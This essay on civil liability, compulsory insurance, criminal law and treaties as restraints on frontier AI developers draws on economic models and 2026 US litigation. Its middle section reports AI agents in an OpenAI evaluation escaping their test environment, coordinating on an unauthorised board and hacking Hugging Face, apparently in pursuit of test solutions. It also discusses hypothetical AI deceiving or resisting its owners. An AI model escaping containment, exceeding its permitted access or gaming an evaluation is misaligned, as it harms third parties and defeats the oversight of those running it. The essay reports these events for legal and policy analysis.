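# Liability, Compulsory Insurance and Criminal Law as Alternatives to an AI Treaty

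## The problem and the four kinds of restraint

Civil liability, compulsory insurance, criminal law and international treaties are four ways governments can restrain frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government can adopt the first three on its own, but a treaty needs other governments. Most of the law and proposals are American, so statements about current law concern the United States unless they name another country.

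The case for restraint starts from a mismatch between who gains and who loses. A developer that releases a stronger model ahead of its rivals gains customers, revenue and investment. If the model then harms someone who never bought it, that person bears the loss, and the product's price does not reflect it. Economists call such a loss an externality. Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, applied the idea to AI in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He noted that a company that destroyed the world would bear some of the loss, since its own people would die too. That share is tiny next to the deaths of eight billion people, so a company that weighs only its own losses will accept more risk than everyone else would want.

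### Whom each instrument binds, and when

| Instrument | Whom it binds | When it acts | Who enforces it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liability | Whoever causes the harm | After harm, though the prospect of a claim can change conduct earlier | The injured party, or sometimes a state attorney general, through a court | Damages; sometimes a court order to stop |
| Compulsory insurance | Companies that carry on the activity | Before the activity starts | A public authority, with the insurer setting price and conditions | No permission to operate, or a fine |
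| Criminal law | Companies and individual officers | Usually after the offence | Public prosecutors | Fines, prison for individuals, court-supervised reform |
| Treaty | States, and developers only through each state's own law | Before harm | The states, by checking on one another | Whatever the states agreed, plus diplomatic or economic pressure |

Civil liability for harm comes mostly from tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. A driver who hits a cyclist may owe the cyclist money under tort law, whether or not the driver committed a crime. Most tort claims depend on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. A driver who was reading messages at the wheel was negligent, but an attentive driver whose well-maintained brakes failed without warning probably was not. In that case, the cyclist may recover nothing from the driver.

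Under strict liability, defendants are liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The economist Robin Hanson's *Foom Liability* (2023) gives dynamite and pet tigers as examples. If a tiger gets out and mauls a neighbour, its owner pays, however sturdy the cage. Hanson's explanation is that courts can judge proper care in familiar activities, such as driving, but struggle to judge it in unfamiliar ones. American common law applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous activities", such as blasting, which remain dangerous even when done with care. Whether training a frontier model belongs in that class is one of the main disputes over AI liability.

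A claimant who wins normally receives compensatory damages. For the cyclist, these cover the hospital bill, lost wages, the bicycle and a sum for pain. In theory, the total leaves the cyclist as well off as if the accident had never happened. A jury may add punitive damages to punish or deter, as it might if the driver had been racing drunk through a school zone. Weil explained to AXRP that American courts allow punitive damages only where the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits how far they may exceed the compensatory award. His proposal would loosen these rules so that a developer whose system caused a small disaster would also pay for the larger disaster it had risked.

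Damages deter only a defendant who can pay them. A driver with no savings loses little more from a judgment of $5 million than from one of $50,000; lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. This is one reason many countries forbid driving without liability cover. An insurance mandate for AI would likewise require a developer to hold a set amount of cover before it trained or released a model. Hanson recommends requiring insurance wherever the possible harm exceeds the wealth of those responsible. The insurer, with its own money at stake, may also refuse cover or charge more for a dangerous project.

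Criminal law differs from both in its purpose and in what the state has to prove. Most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. Taking an umbrella from a rack, for example, is theft only if the taker knows it belongs to someone else and means to keep it. Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, argues in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) that damages only move money between two parties, while a conviction publicly condemns the conduct. A conviction can also support an order to withdraw a model, or put a company on probation while it builds a compliance programme. Criminal law is difficult to apply to AI because a system has no legal personality and no guilty mind, and often no employee intended what it did.

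Under treaty-based restraint, states promise one another to impose and verify limits on AI development. Fishing agreements have the same structure. The countries around a sea agree on a total catch, each divides its share among its own boats and fines captains who exceed it, and inspectors check the landings. A country that stays outside the agreement can keep fishing while the others hold back, so participation matters as much as the limit. The agreement binds the countries and applies to a captain only through the law of the country whose flag the boat flies. An AI treaty would likewise need national law to reach a developer, and states could use fines, licences or criminal penalties to carry it out.

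### Harms a court can compensate and harms it cannot

Suppose an AI system breaks into a company's servers, costing the company $3 million in repairs and lost business. A court can order the developer to pay that sum. Weil distinguished such cases from what he calls "practically non-compensable" harms, or uninsurable risks, which he told AXRP come in several forms. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. A lesser catastrophe might leave survivors but no working courts. A disaster could also leave the courts and the developer in place but cause more damage than any company or insurer could pay for.

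The last of these limits is lower than it may seem. Weil believes current insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, so a policy of that size would cover about 1,000 deaths. At the same rate, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, a thousand times the policy. Weil added that courts in tort cases value a death somewhat lower, so the policy would cover slightly more deaths, but there would still be a limit. His paper put the limit at a trillion dollars, though he considers the true figure an open question that someone would have to settle before courts or legislatures put his scheme into practice.

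Below the line, the main practical questions are whether the victim can prove the claim and whether the developer can pay. Above it, a promise of compensation means little, because everyone knows the developer could not keep it. Insurance raises the sum available, but it is also limited. Criminal punishment does not depend on the defendant's wealth, but a prosecution that waits for the harm, like a lawsuit, comes too late if the harm is extinction. Limits that apply before training or release avoid this problem, whether they are set by a treaty or by national law, but they require someone to decide in advance what to forbid.

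### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test, with reduced safeguards, of how well AI agents could find and exploit flaws in software. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They left the closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, including roughly two and a half days of activity inside its own systems. Its investigators believe the agents were looking for solutions to the test. OpenAI said the models had acted without malicious intent, and Fortune (2026) quoted it as saying they acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

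Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour. METR estimated that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. These numbers are only estimates because the investigators had an enormous volume of records, used other AI agents to help read them, and had no record of some activity (Exame, *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA*, 2026). OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at events between July 7 and July 13 (Fortune, 2026).

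The main victim was Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace the credentials and hire outside investigators. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and later said the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to security tests. According to Slabe, the agents also hacked at least one other company.

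At the time of that disclosure, Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it. OpenAI announced its part on July 21. Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had learned of it. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That admission would matter in a negligence claim because it bears on what a careful developer would have known and done.

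The breach prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs, and it disclosed three intrusions it had overlooked, from environments it had wrongly believed to be sealed. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. California's attorney general has since alleged that OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, 27 of which it had made public. As IBTimes UK points out, that does not mean 80 successful attacks, and the allegation remains unproven.

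The damage to Hugging Face was well within what a court could award, but the company did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack a crime and asked OpenAI to commit $100 million in computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, took his answers as a hint that the company was too small to fight a frontier developer in court. Slabe considers the choice rational for a smaller firm that depends on the wider industry, and points out that Hugging Face may have recovered its losses privately. The incident shows that civil liability has a weakness whatever the size of the harm, because it depends on someone with the right to sue choosing to do so.

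### From a blog post to the lawsuits of 2026

The proposal to use liability against extreme AI risk predates the incident. Hanson published his post in 2023, amid calls for a pause in AI development. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson thought this less likely than many of his readers did, and he wanted a policy that would impose little burden if he was right and help a great deal if they were. He argued that every such catastrophe has many possible near misses, in which the system tries to deceive or resist its owners and fails. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, he reasoned, they would also work to prevent the catastrophe.

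He offered a formula for the damages, D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose, with M above zero and F above one. N counts how many of eight warning features helped cause the harm. These include self-improvement, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner and theft of property. If, for illustration, the harm is $2 million, M is $1 million and F is 3, the developer owes $81 million when three features contributed and $729 million when five did. The formula is meant to raise the payment steeply as the event comes closer to disaster.

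Early responses raised much of what was debated later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the foom scenario, said he could see such a regime helping if it "were enforced worldwide", which no single country's courts can ensure. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, in a reply also titled *Foom Liability* (2023), at first took the plan for a disguised near-total ban, but on reflection preferred it to any likely pause or ban. The blogger wanted the most ambitious laboratories worldwide to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, reasoning that whoever stood to pay would study the risks more carefully than politicians would. In a LessWrong discussion of *Foom Liability*, a sceptic objected that liability attaches to harms, not risks, and that nobody had described an actionable harm short of extinction. The July 2026 incident is now a possible example, although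 it was far milder than anything in Hanson's scenario.

Weil's January 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, developed the idea into a detailed proposal for American law that combined strict liability with a new use of punitive damages. Estimates of the danger have not converged since. Exame reported that Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked, told an audience in November 2026 that he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. Hanson wanted a rule that did not depend on anyone's forecast because of this kind of disagreement.

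By 2026 legislatures and courts had taken up the argument, though seldom in the form Hanson and Weil had proposed. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in Congress by late August, would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1 over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the grounds.

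After the Hugging Face attack, Alabama joined other states in a letter demanding an account from OpenAI and then issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced on August 24. By the end of September, a lawsuit had asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). California sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. By then, at least eight other states were suing the company over harm from ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

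## How the prospect of damages changes a developer's choices

The lawsuits of 2026 concern things developers have already done, but the economic case for liability is about earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model at all and how much to spend on making it safe. A developer that expects to pay for damage should make those decisions differently. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the field, sets out economists' standard model of this effect, which is built around drivers and factories.

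### Choosing how much care to take

Let x be the amount a developer spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and H the harm an accident would do. More spending makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)H, the spending on care plus the expected harm. The best level of care minimizes this sum. At that level, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar.

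Suppose a better-sealed test environment costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm falls from $100 million to $50 million, which saves society more than the precaution costs, so it is worth buying. Assume for now that the developer could pay the whole $10 billion.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the accident however careful it was. Without the precaution, it expects to pay $100 million in damages. With the precaution, it expects to pay $70 million, of which $20 million is for the precaution and $50 million is for damages. Society faces the same sums. The developer buys the precaution because doing so lowers its expected costs.

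Under negligence, a developer pays damages only if a court finds its care inadequate. A court applying the economic test would find a developer negligent for omitting a $20 million precaution that prevents $50 million of expected harm. The developer can therefore skip the precaution and face $100 million in expected damages, or spend $20 million on it and owe no damages, so it buys the precaution under this rule too. It has no reason to spend more than the court requires, because the extra care would save it nothing.

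A court has to measure the harm under either rule, but under negligence it must also establish what the developer did and what it should have done, which requires some estimate of p(x). Shavell shows that developers who expect courts to make mistakes about care may spend too much on it to leave a margin. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) considers strict liability easier to administer for frontier AI, since judges and juries would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

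### How much of the activity, and which precautions

Developers can take equal care and still cause different numbers of accidents. Even with the sealed test environment, a 0.5% chance of disaster remains, which amounts to $50 million of expected harm. Under negligence, a careful developer is not liable for that loss, so the victims bear it.

Suppose the project would earn the developer $60 million before any safety spending. Its full cost to society is $70 million, so it is not worth doing. Under a negligence rule, the developer counts only the $20 million precaution, expects a profit of $40 million and goes ahead. Under strict liability, it counts all $70 million and drops the project. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules by how well they reduce accident losses. It separates care from the "activity level", which is how much of a dangerous activity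 someone does. For a driver this is the number of miles driven, and for a frontier developer it might be the number of training runs or releases. Courts could in principle treat excessive activity as negligent, but they would have to work out what each trip or training run was worth.

Negligence also fails to encourage precautions that a court cannot observe or assess. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. No court can reconstruct that, so checking more often doesn't help the driver in a negligence case. Under strict liability, it saves the driver money whenever it prevents a crash, because the driver would have had to pay for the harm.

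Weil applies the same reasoning to safety research. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, and that a negligence standard would require only well-established practices. A developer that must pay for harm even when it follows those practices has a reason to look for new ones. He told AXRP that a developer unsure of a system's safety should be willing to wait six months for better tools to examine it. This argument for strict liability is stronger when more useful precautions remain undiscovered. There may be few left in a mature industry, but frontier AI is far from mature.

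Strict liability has a corresponding weakness on the victim's side, because a company sure of full compensation has less reason to secure its own servers. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence. In Shavell's model, this defence defeats the claim of a victim who failed to take reasonable care, which gives both sides the right incentive to be careful. But it doesn't make victims reduce their exposure, for example by connecting fewer systems to the internet.

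The need for liability also depends on who gets hurt. Customers who understand a product's dangers will pay less for it, so the developer loses money on an unsafe product even without a lawsuit. People who aren't customers can't put this pressure on the developer. Hugging Face, for example, had never bought the OpenAI agents that attacked it, so it could not have punished OpenAI by refusing to buy them.

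### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

So far the developer has been able to pay the full damages. If it has only $1 billion in assets and everything else is unchanged, the $10 billion accident would take all of its assets and leave victims with $9 billion in uncompensated losses. Its expected payment under strict liability is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, without the precaution and $5 million with it. The developer would therefore not spend $20 million on the precaution to save $5 million, even though the precaution would reduce expected harm by $50 million.

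Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed this failure formally. In general, a developer under strict liability minimises

x + p(x) · min(H, A)

where A is its assets and min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. While A is below H, a poorer developer takes less care. Once H has passed A, making the accident worse changes nothing. The developer with $1 billion has the same financial reason to prevent a $10 billion accident as to prevent a $10 trillion one, because either would cost it $1 billion. This is why ordinary damages cannot deter extreme harms in proportion to their size.

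Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may build a plant that should not be built at all. The $1 billion developer is in the same position with the $60 million project. It skips the precaution and proceeds, expecting to pay $10 million in damages when the expected harm is $100 million.

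Negligence gives the developer a somewhat stronger reason than strict liability to take the precaution, provided the court would require it, because taking it removes the expected payment altogether rather than only halving it.

| Developer's assets | Expected payment saved, strict liability | Expected payment saved, negligence | Does it buy the $20 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million | Under neither rule |
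| $3 billion | $15 million | $30 million | Only under negligence |
| $5 billion | $25 million | $50 million | Under both |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million | Under both |

The developer breaks even at $4 billion in assets under strict liability and at $2 billion under negligence, so it can have far less than the full $10 billion and still take the right precaution.

Shavell assumed that care takes effort and leaves the injurer's assets intact. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking, with more care under strict liability, when care costs money. Claimants cannot take money already spent on safety, so care is a little cheaper for a firm that an accident would bankrupt. The effect is small in the example, because with a 0.5% chance of an accident, having $20 million less to lose is worth $100,000.

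A firm that cannot pay damages in full also has little reason to insure voluntarily. Shavell describes someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. If this person bought full cover, 70 percent of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

His remedies include most of the tools governments are now considering for AI. A state can require insurance, though insured firms may take less care if insurers cannot see what they do. It can require minimum assets, but that shuts out firms that could easily pay for the expected harm of their activity but not for the worst case. It can also hold liable a parent company or another party with control over the injurer. Direct regulation and criminal penalties, including prison, do not depend on the firm's wealth, but regulation needs a well-informed regulator and criminal punishment is expensive to impose.

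Shavell's 2005 survey also discusses a tax equal to the expected harm. The developer with $1 billion could not pay for a $10 billion accident, but it could pay a $100 million tax in advance. If the precaution cut the tax to $50 million, the developer would buy it. Weil considers the rate of such a tax hard to set for AI because nobody can measure how much a laboratory's particular decisions add to the risk, whereas one can roughly measure the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide.

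### When the developer may never face a claim

A developer with ample money may still escape paying, because the victim may not know who caused the harm, may lack proof, or may decide that a lawsuit is not worth the trouble. If an accident does $10 million of damage and there is a one-in-four chance that a court will hold the developer liable, the developer pays an average of $2.5 million per accident and so takes too little care.

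Economists correct for this by dividing the harm by the chance of being held liable. For a $10 million harm with a one-in-four chance of liability, the court would award $40 million, of which $10 million is compensation and $30 million is punitive damages. The developer's average payment would then equal the harm. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell argue that to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only where the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If the developer was certain to pay, extra damages could push it into wasteful precautions or out of a useful activity. In his survey, Shavell contrasts a firm that dumps toxic waste at night with one that causes harm in plain view. The increased damages apply to the first firm but not the second, even if both behaved equally badly.

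American courts require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, but these may be unrelated to the defendant's chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2010) would drop that requirement, and also criticizes the US Supreme Court's use of ten times compensatory damages as a ceiling on punitive damages. The award above would fall within the ceiling because its punitive part is three times the compensation. If the chance of liability were one in twenty, the rule would call for $200 million, of which $190 million, or 19 times the compensation, would be punitive. Weil agrees that courts have been reluctant to allow such multiples, but notes that some precedents support them.

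A multiplier cannot make a developer pay money it does not have. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, treats escaping liability and insolvency as separate problems for this kind of reason, whereas earlier writers had often treated them as one. A developer with $1 billion and a one-in-four chance of being held liable will pay at most $250 million per accident on average, however large the award. The multiplier therefore works fully for harms up to $250 million and progressively less well above that. Weil's proposal for uninsurable risks also relies on punitive damages, but for catastrophes that could have happened and did not.

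### Managers, bailouts and misjudged risks

In the model, a company is a single decision-maker that counts every future dollar and knows the odds. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several ways real companies differ from this and finds many of them in the frontier AI industry. He works for an AI insurance company and argues for an insurance mandate, so he has an interest in finding problems that insurers could correct. But the problems are familiar in economics, and the $10 billion example shows how much each could matter.

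Under strict liability, the precaution saves $50 million for a developer rich enough to pay damages in full. The developer will buy it as long as the person deciding counts at least $20 million of that saving, or 40%.

A manager with a short horizon may give less weight to damages that fall due later. Suppose her pay depends on the next two years and only a quarter of the expected damages would fall due in that time. She counts only $12.5 million in savings from the precaution and turns it down. Slow courts make this worse, because a judgment can arrive years after the accident, when the manager has left. Investors could correct this by paying less for shares in a company with a large hidden liability, but they would first have to know about the risk.

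An expected bailout weakens a developer's incentive to take precautions, just as a shortage of assets does. If the developer believes that the government would cover everything above $3 billion, the precaution saves it only $15 million, so it decides against the precaution. Economists call this charity hazard. It affects even a developer wealthy enough to pay more, because the bailout limits its losses to less than it could pay. A government could announce in advance that it will not rescue anyone, but developers may not believe it if hospitals, banks and the armed forces have come to depend on their systems.

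Underestimating the risk can do even more harm. A developer that believes an accident is a tenth as likely as it really is expects to save only $5 million. Trout considers overconfidence likely in a young industry with many venture-funded start-ups. He also points to the winner's curse, in which the company that goes ahead with a venture is often the most optimistic of several that assessed it, and probably too optimistic. A legislature could multiply damages by ten to offset a tenfold error, but it would then overcharge every developer that had judged the risk correctly. To address the problem, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, which would give a more cautious party a say in the developer's decisions.

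A negligence rule again works better when a developer gives expected damages too little weight. Meeting the court's standard saves the developer the whole $100 million in expected damages, so it needs to count only 20% of that saving to justify the precaution. The short-sighted manager and the developer expecting a bailout would both buy the precaution, but the developer that sees only a tenth of the danger still would not. This advantage exists only for precautions a court knows to require, so it is weakest for the undiscovered ones that Weil wants to encourage.

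Competition may also lead a developer to release too soon, even if it bears the full cost of any accident. If the best precaution is to delay a release by six months, the developer may lose its customers to a rival. Society loses less than the developer does, because the rival serves those customers in the meantime. Trout finds that a race for market share in frontier AI draws research spending away from safety. He adds that each company has a reason to leave safety research to others, because it has large upfront costs and much of its benefit goes to competitors.

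### Four tests for choosing between liability and regulation

A government that doubts that liability will work can set safety rules instead. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argues that the choice should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

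The case for liability is stronger where companies understand their activities better than officials do. Weil believes this is true of frontier AI, since most of the expertise is in the laboratories and a regulator would have to update its rules constantly. He adds that a jury has seen how a system failed, while a regulator must write its rules beforehand. But a developer can know more than the government and still know too little. OpenAI, for example, noticed an attack by its own agents later than Hugging Face did, and Weil himself says that even the leading laboratories don't know how to build safe systems. The difference in knowledge still favours liability on balance, because a regulator would start with the same ignorance and less access.

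Whether a developer could pay damages depends on the size of the harm. A company such as Google could pay for a $3 million intrusion or even a $10 billion accident, though some smaller developers could not pay for the accident. No developer could pay $10 trillion for a million deaths. For harms on that scale, developers' inability to pay is a strong reason to prefer rules that apply before the accident.

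It is less clear whether a developer would avoid being sued. Weil expects harm from AI to be easier to trace than harm from greenhouse gases. The Hugging Face attack only partly supports his view. Hugging Face did not know at first whose models had attacked it, and when it found out, it chose not to sue.

Tracing harm to a developer is harder when several might be responsible. Courts traditionally require a better than 50% chance that the defendant caused the loss. If three developers' models were equally likely to have produced a piece of malicious code, each would have a one-in-three chance of being the source, so none would pay. Developers that foresee this have little financial reason to prevent the harm. Courts have sometimes divided liability by probability instead, in which case each of the three would pay a third of the damages. Other harms have no plausible defendant under either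 rule. In one of Weil's examples, Meta releases a model openly, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI rushes out a dangerous system in response. He thinks no court would make Meta pay for the result.

Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts and lawyers work only after harm has occurred, while inspectors work every year. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell's survey cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. A frontier AI regulator would also have only a few developers to supervise, rather than millions of drivers, which removes one source of regulatory cost. If a model did small amounts of harm to millions of users, proving each loss separately could cost more than preventing all of them.

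For frontier developers, the tests support liability when a harm can be traced and the company can pay for it. For catastrophes, they support regulation, because the developer's inability to pay outweighs its better knowledge. Shavell similarly thought that, in other industries, liability suited the typical tort, while serious hazards to health or the environment called for direct regulation. His paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* found that using both is generally better than using either alone, since regulators lack knowledge and lawsuits miss some injurers or fail to collect from them.

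Economists disagree about whether following the rules should protect a company from lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that displacing litigation with regulation can be efficient when an activity's benefits to society exceed the expected harm from too few precautions. Their argument applies to AI if fear of mistaken verdicts would keep developers from building valuable systems. Weil would instead reward the benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes and leave developers to pay for the harm. He wants any new regulatory statute to include a savings clause stating that the statute does not displace tort claims.

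## What claimants must prove under current law

In the simplest version of the economic model, a developer that causes harm pays for it, but real claimants first have to win their case. In an American negligence suit, they must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused their harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. Someone suing over a defective product must prove the defect instead of the breach. Most of these rules are judge-made state law, though pending bills would change several. Many of the examples here come from California, where OpenAI has its headquarters and faces many of its lawsuits.

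### When somebody else does the harm

Duty is seldom in dispute when a company's own activity injures someone. California's Civil Code holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Since January 2026, it has also barred anyone who develops or uses an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. In a California court, OpenAI could not defend itself against a claim over the attack on Hugging Face simply by blaming its AI agents, but it could still argue that it had been careful or that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

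Duty is harder to establish when a user causes harm with a model's help. Courts do not usually hold one person liable for another's crime unless they have a special relationship. California's best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and later did so. The state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

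A woman who sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026 alleges a comparable failure to act. According to the complaint, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces in part, ChatGPT fed the delusions of her former boyfriend, who was stalking her. OpenAI's automated safety system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed his account, but an employee restored it the next day. When the woman later reported him, the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and, she alleges, did nothing. If she can prove this, her case is much stronger than an ordinary misuse claim, because OpenAI would have known who was dangerous and whom he was targeting. But if the duty to act depends on what a company knows, a company could reduce its liability by monitoring users less, unless courts also ask what a careful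 company would have known.

A company that had no such warning would naturally argue that the criminal alone is responsible. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company argued chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. More than 30 other suits concern a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

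A third party's crime generally breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant should have foreseen it. A developer whose model helped someone build a weapon would make the same argument as OpenAI, but the developer's own published warnings about that danger would count against it.

### Fault, defects and evidence

To prove a breach, the claimant must show what the developer did and what a careful developer would have done instead. Most of the evidence is in the developer's logs and internal messages. A court can order the company to hand these over, but usually only after the claimant has alleged enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents did on its own machines, but it could not see what OpenAI's staff had noticed. Delangue asked OpenAI to release complete records of the models' activity, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't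 suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

Even a state can struggle to get such records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, starts with more power than a private claimant because he can issue subpoenas before he sues. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports.

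Injured chatbot users are better placed in one respect, because they or their families often have records of the conversations. These show what the model wrote, but not why the company designed it that way. Product liability makes this gap less of a problem, since the claimant does not have to prove that the company was careless. In California, once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. For a language model, the claimant would probably need an expert to explain how the company could have trained it differently.

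Product liability traditionally doesn't cover services, so developers argue that chatbots are services. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had believed he was in love with a chatbot on Character.ai, an app where users talk to invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the product claims. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the judge reasoned that the claims arose from design features, such as the lack of age confirmation, and not from ideas the chatbot expressed.

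Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling resolved. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats it as a decision that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as open. The ruling allowed claims about the app's design to proceed, but the parties settled before the case reached a jury or an appeal court. It was an early decision by a trial judge, and other courts are free to disagree with it.

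OpenAI told the Florida court that ChatGPT is not a product, and in San Francisco it has called ChatGPT a "software based service". The San Francisco court is handling twelve suits together, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, over the death of a 16-year-old boy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the claimants' description of eight of them. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In four, the claimants argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a criminal law against deliberately aiding suicide. This would let them avoid a dispute over what reasonable care requires, but they would have to show that the company's design choices count as deliberately aiding suicide.

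Developers also have two defences that could end a case before a jury hears it. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. It fits chatbots poorly because the model writes its own replies. The other defence is the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed Character to invoke its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

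Claimants try to avoid both defences by suing over design instead of content. This worked in June 2026, when a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child. Meta expects to win on appeal, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Even if the approach survives, state law can limit it. A federal court in New York dismissed design-based gambling addiction claims against DraftKings because New York law required a physical injury.

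### Causation and losses the law leaves out

A claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the breach or defect. In a suicide case, the defence can point to earlier illness or other influences, and courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. The claimant may be able to rebut some of these arguments if the conversations show the person's intentions changing. Hugging Face would find causation easier to prove, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents carried out the attack.

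Hugging Face would have difficulty recovering because of the kind of loss it suffered. Courts readily compensate injuries and damaged property, but in negligence cases they often refuse to compensate purely economic loss, such as lost business. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a months-long leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover in negligence because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The court feared liability with no clear limit. An AI agent that shut down a payment network for a day could cause the same kind of loss across the economy.

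Hacking victims can also sue under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion. These costs make up most of Hugging Face's known losses. But the Act generally requires intentional or knowing access, and it excludes claims for negligently designed software. A claimant would have to show that OpenAI intended an intrusion that the company says it did not know about at the time.

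Customers' contracts may also limit what they can recover. OpenAI's standard consumer terms have capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid over the previous year. California courts will not enforce such a cap against a fraud claim, and a manufacturer cannot use one to escape strict liability for injuring a consumer. Children can usually cancel their contracts. The caps therefore matter most to businesses, such as a bank that loses money because an AI agent makes a mistake. They do not bind bystanders, who never agreed to them.

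### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

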